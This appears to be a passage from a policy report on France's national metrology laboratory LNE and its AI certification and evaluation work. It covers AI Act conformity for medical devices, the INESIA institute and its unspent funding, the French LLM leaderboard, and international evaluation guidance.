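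BYCYB offers certification to both ISO 42001 and LNE's AI process standard. The staff LNE transferred there came from cybersecurity certification, so BYCYB may need help from LNE's AI evaluators on the more technical audits. BYCYB's *Certificat* (2025), issued to a client for information security, states that LNE grants BYCYB the right to use the LNE mark and that the client may use it too. A buyer who sees the mark may assume that LNE did the audit, so BYCYB's work can still affect LNE's reputation.

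Cofrac audited BYCYB in May 2025 and accredited it in time for the August start. The accreditation does not cover AI processes, though LNE's description of it as covering products, services and processes, "notably" cash-register systems, could give the impression that it does. Cofrac's *Attestation d'accréditation* (2026) for products, services and processes, valid from 18 February 2026, lists only cash-register systems. The one for management systems, valid from 2 June, lists information security under ISO 27001 and the hosting of health data, but not ISO 42001.

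BYCYB can still sell AI certificates because they are voluntary. Cofrac has examined how the company runs audits in general, which should give buyers some confidence, but as of June 2026 it had not accredited BYCYB to certify AI. This matters to customers who buy a certificate as independent proof, and BYCYB would do well to seek that accreditation.

### Medical devices and the AI Act

Certification is often compulsory for medical devices. Under the EU regulation on medical devices, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, and GMED is one of these bodies. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality management and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. Software that contains AI goes through the same procedure. The GMED group has nearly 300 staff, about twelve times as many as BYCYB.

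The AI Act adds requirements to this procedure. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, and that body then checks the AI requirements together with the medical ones. LNE's two assignments for Median were practice for this check. In the first, LNE studied the technical documents that Article 11 of the Act requires, interviewed the teams and reported on how mature their processes were. In the second, it ran the performance test, which it based on Article 15, covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither assignment replaces the notified body's decision.

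Most other high-risk systems don't need a notified body. The Act lets providers of software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers do the conformity assessment themselves, although some biometric systems need a third party. A company can use LNE's tests or a BYCYB certificate as supporting evidence, but the Act doesn't require it to buy either. The law may therefore increase the weak demand for LNE's tests less than one might expect.

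The timetable has also become less certain. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Median prepared early, but other companies may prefer to wait. When the EU extended the transition periods for medical devices and began to simplify the rules, some manufacturers put off their certification projects by several years, and GMED found it hard to plan its workload. A delay to the AI Act could affect LNE and BYCYB in the same way.

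## What LNE does in INESIA and in European and international testing

In May 2024, eight months before the government launched INESIA, LNE and Inria agreed to set up a joint AI evaluation centre. Thomas Grenon signed for LNE and Bruno Sportisse for Inria. The agreement had three aims, according to LNE's *AI* (2024), the announcement of the partnership:

- research on security risks, and on methods for evaluating general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots
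- new tests and test facilities for companies and public bodies, starting with uses that fall under the AI Act
- a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform

The third aim was ambitious, since Delaborde was still asking in 2025 which units and metrics suited AI. De Mercey and Pillet describe it as recurring evaluation campaigns, which is more realistic. LNE mentions no certificate for a general-purpose model in its account of its 2025 AI work.

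### How INESIA works

The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, a few days before the AI summit in Paris. INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ staff, sign contracts or hold money in its own name. Two government departments steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the DGE, which also supervises LNE. Four existing bodies do the technical work: LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a unit of experts that helps the state regulate digital services.

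LNE is a founding member of INESIA but does not head it. When LNE (2025) announced the launch, it named Clara Chappaz, the minister who inaugurated the institute, but did not name anyone who coordinates it or represents LNE there. Delaborde would be the obvious choice for the technical work.

INESIA evaluates the performance and reliability of AI models, helps the authorities apply AI regulation, and analyses systemic risks to national security. LNE's experience fits the first task best, and its work on the AI Act fits the second. ANSSI and the SGDSN are better placed to judge security threats, though they may need LNE's test methods.

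The government planned to fund INESIA from existing France 2030 programmes, chiefly a €36 million "grand challenge" on evaluating AI, rather than give it a new budget. De Mercey and Pillet reported that none of this money had been used. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, lists seven programmes for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI, with a total budget of €221 million. At 30 June 2025, six of them had committed their entire budgets, while the seventh, INESIA's, had committed and paid nothing.

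The government had not yet chosen an operator, the body that would award the money and pay it out. INESIA can't do this itself because it isn't a legal entity. The delay matters to LNE because even a tenth of the money would be about three times its income from AI research contracts in 2024.

In early 2025 LNE was also still waiting for the SGDSN and the DGE to give it a roadmap. LNE says it began its INESIA work that year but does not mention a roadmap, so its projects are the best guide to its share of the work.

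### Comparing language models

One of these projects is the Open LLM French Leaderboard, an open-source platform that compares how well large language models suit French language and culture. Such a test can catch mistakes that an English one would miss. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for help with a "bac blanc" means a mock exam, but a model that translates word by word might take the phrase to mean a white ferry.

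Inria led the development of the leaderboard, according to the Cour des comptes. It is hosted in an account of the government's AI coordination team, which Delaborde's predecessor, Guillaume Avrin, joined after working at LNE. LNE says it contributed on behalf of INESIA but does not specify how.

A leaderboard ranks models even when their scores are too close to show which is better. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the country's AI safety institute gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly.

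When both models have answered the same questions, evaluators can learn more from the questions where the models' results differ. Suppose the higher-scoring model got ten questions right that the other got wrong, and the other got six right that the higher-scoring model got wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time, so the four-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. A leaderboard needs far more questions, or should show such models as tied.

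Public test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, so the Canadian institute recommends keeping a large share of the questions private and suggests that impartial third parties hold them. LNE would be a natural choice, since it already has to keep its customers' data confidential. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and allowing such checks is one of the main benefits of an open platform.

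LNE also took part in a study of how evaluations of language models differ across ten languages. What was then the international network of AI safety institutes ran the study to improve and harmonise the way evaluators work. The study may have grown out of a 2024 project, mentioned by de Mercey and Pillet, in which LNE helped compare models' performance in different languages. That project was due to become part of INESIA.

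Such comparisons are difficult because the test can change with the language. Evaluators often use another language model to grade the answers. A model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly in both French and Japanese. If the grader recognises 98% of the correct answers in French but only 88% in Japanese, the model will score about 88 in French and 79 in Japanese. It would seem worse in Japanese, although the whole gap came from the grader. A poor translation of the questions could also create a false gap.

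The remedy is to have people grade some of the answers too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first joint guide, recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluation in ten languages would need a sample in each, so at 200 answers per language, people would have to grade 2,000. Few laboratories have staff who can read all ten languages, which gives national institutes a good practical reason to share the work.

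### The international network and its guide

The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members confirmed the change of name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because LNE is a metrology laboratory, a network devoted to measurement suits it better than one devoted to safety in general, and may adopt its methods more readily.

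France joined the network before it launched INESIA, although LNE credits the institute's creation with bringing France in. The network dates from November 2024, and Avrin already counted France as a member that December in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT* (2024), his review of the national AI strategy.

The members finished their guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for third-party evaluators such as LNE. According to the guide, evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and only then choose a test. LNE's evaluation plans follow much the same order.

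The guide is more helpful on fairness between models. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they can sometimes vary how they ask the questions. If a ministry wants to know how two models handle a standard instruction, both should get that instruction. If it wants to know the best each model can do, evaluators may need to find the wording that works for each. They should then record every change so that others can tell whether one model had more help.

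The guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and the interpretation of results. These are large gaps, because companies increasingly use models as agents. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

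INESIA contributed a separate paper on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power or experts. According to UK AISI's summary, they should establish which decision the test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change the next step. They should start with light tests and go further only if those reveal something.

This can save a lot of work. A public agency might reject any chatbot that gives wrong answers more than 5% of the time. If a quick test of 100 typical questions finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably at least 13%, and the agency can reject the chatbot without paying for a larger test. If the quick test finds four errors, the agency needs to ask more questions before deciding. The advice suits LNE, whose small AI team can't test everything in depth.

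### Testing for European authorities and companies

In April 2025 LNE joined a group of evaluators at the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. The group is meant to harmonise test methods, while the Commission enforces the rules. The EU's code of practice for these models already requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (it holds in real use) and reproducibility (another evaluator can obtain it again). Metrologists have long dealt with similar problems, so LNE has relevant experience to contribute.

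LNE develops the evaluation tools for NoLeFa-84, a six-partner project funded by the European Commission, and chooses the case studies for validating them. The partners are preparing test facilities for market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that can order an unsafe or illegal product off the market. The "84" probably refers to Article 84 of the AI Act, which provides for such facilities.

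An authority might, for example, suspect that recruitment software rejects applicants with foreign names. It could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and count how often the software treats them differently. Before relying on this tool, LNE could check that it detects bias in software known to be biased and finds none in software without bias. This step is essential because a company that loses the right to sell its product will probably challenge the test in court.

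The Cour des comptes says France coordinates the only project preparing such facilities for the EU. It calls this project TestAI, which may be the same project as NoLeFa because their purposes are so similar.

LNE also works with companies through its membership in three of the EU's testing and experimentation facilities, which cover health, smart cities, and farming and food. These are networks of laboratories that offer subsidised tests through a single portal and help small companies prepare for the AI Act. The Cour des comptes says start-ups can use them free of charge, but LNE has offered small companies discounts at LE.IA, so the price may depend on the service.

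By mid-2025, France had committed all of its own €7.4 million for four of these facilities and paid out €5.8 million. The Cour des comptes also notes that France was among the winners in all five EU calls for such facilities, a point Avrin had made in very similar words in his review a year earlier. These wins are good evidence that French bodies write strong bids, but the number of companies that later pay for tests without a subsidy would be a better measure of success.

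These two kinds of work could conflict. LNE might help a start-up prepare its product for the AI Act and later have to test the same product for an authority that suspects it of breaking the law. If LNE then found a serious fault, it might have to admit having missed the fault the first time. Separate teams would reduce the problem, but that is hard in such a small department. LNE could also leave such cases to another partner. There is some time to settle this. According to ACPR (2026), the French banking supervisor, the rules for uses such as recruitment will apply only from 2 December 2027 under a political agreement reached in May 2026.

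In LLMs4EU, LNE helps lead the creation of a network of test centres for language models. The project comes from ALT-EDIC, a European language technology consortium that France initiated, with 25 member states and €88 million in funding. It will give companies good data for building models that comply with the AI Act and EU data protection law. The project covers energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. Tests for particular sectors are useful because a high rank on a general leaderboard is weak evidence that a model can do a specific task, such as correctly explaining a Slovenian electricity bill.

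LNE also sits on an International Electrotechnical Commission task force that is planning how to certify smart products such as drones, surveillance cameras and medical devices. The certification would come under the CB Scheme, in which certifiers in many countries accept each other's test reports. A manufacturer could then have a drone tested once, perhaps by LNE, and use the report in several markets.

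### One authority or four existing bodies

Before INESIA existed, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne proposed a stronger body in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*. This French AI authority would rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI and help companies manage those risks. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the think tank thought France was behind. As a first step, it wanted an evaluation centre in 2024.

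With INESIA, the government chose to connect existing bodies rather than create a new authority. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main national specialists. According to Indiplomacy, Chappaz said the institute would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence. Both reasons would apply equally to a new authority. The stronger argument for the government's choice is that France has few people who can test AI, and a new authority would probably have had to hire them from LNE, Inria and the others.

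The government also oversold INESIA when its press kit, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), called the institute a first in Europe. France was the first EU country to set up such an institute, but the United Kingdom already had one.

The four members' joint work gives the government some support. All four worked with the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency on a cyber-risk analysis of AI, which 19 countries co-signed. ANSSI then used the analysis as the basis for an exercise on cyberattacks against AI systems (ANSSI, 2025). But ANSSI led the analysis, and Inria led the French leaderboard. Both projects show that the members can cooperate when one of them leads, and neither clearly needed INESIA.

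Institut Montaigne mainly called for rigorous evaluation of the most advanced models, but none of the INESIA work that LNE describes for 2025 is a risk assessment of a particular advanced model. The SGDSN may have good reasons to keep such assessments secret, so their absence from LNE's account is only weak evidence that nobody carries them out. But it does mean that the public can't judge how well INESIA performs one of its three tasks.

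The unspent €36 million is a better argument for an authority, which could have held its own budget. But a new body might also have had to wait. The Cour des comptes found delays of up to three years in other France 2030 AI programmes and partly blamed the plan's complicated governance. An authority that both judged AI models and advised the companies that make them would also have had the same impartiality problem as LNE.

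The government could solve the funding problem without creating an authority. Bpifrance already pays out money for several other AI programmes and could do the same for INESIA. LNE would be a poor choice of operator because it would hand out money that its own AI department needs.
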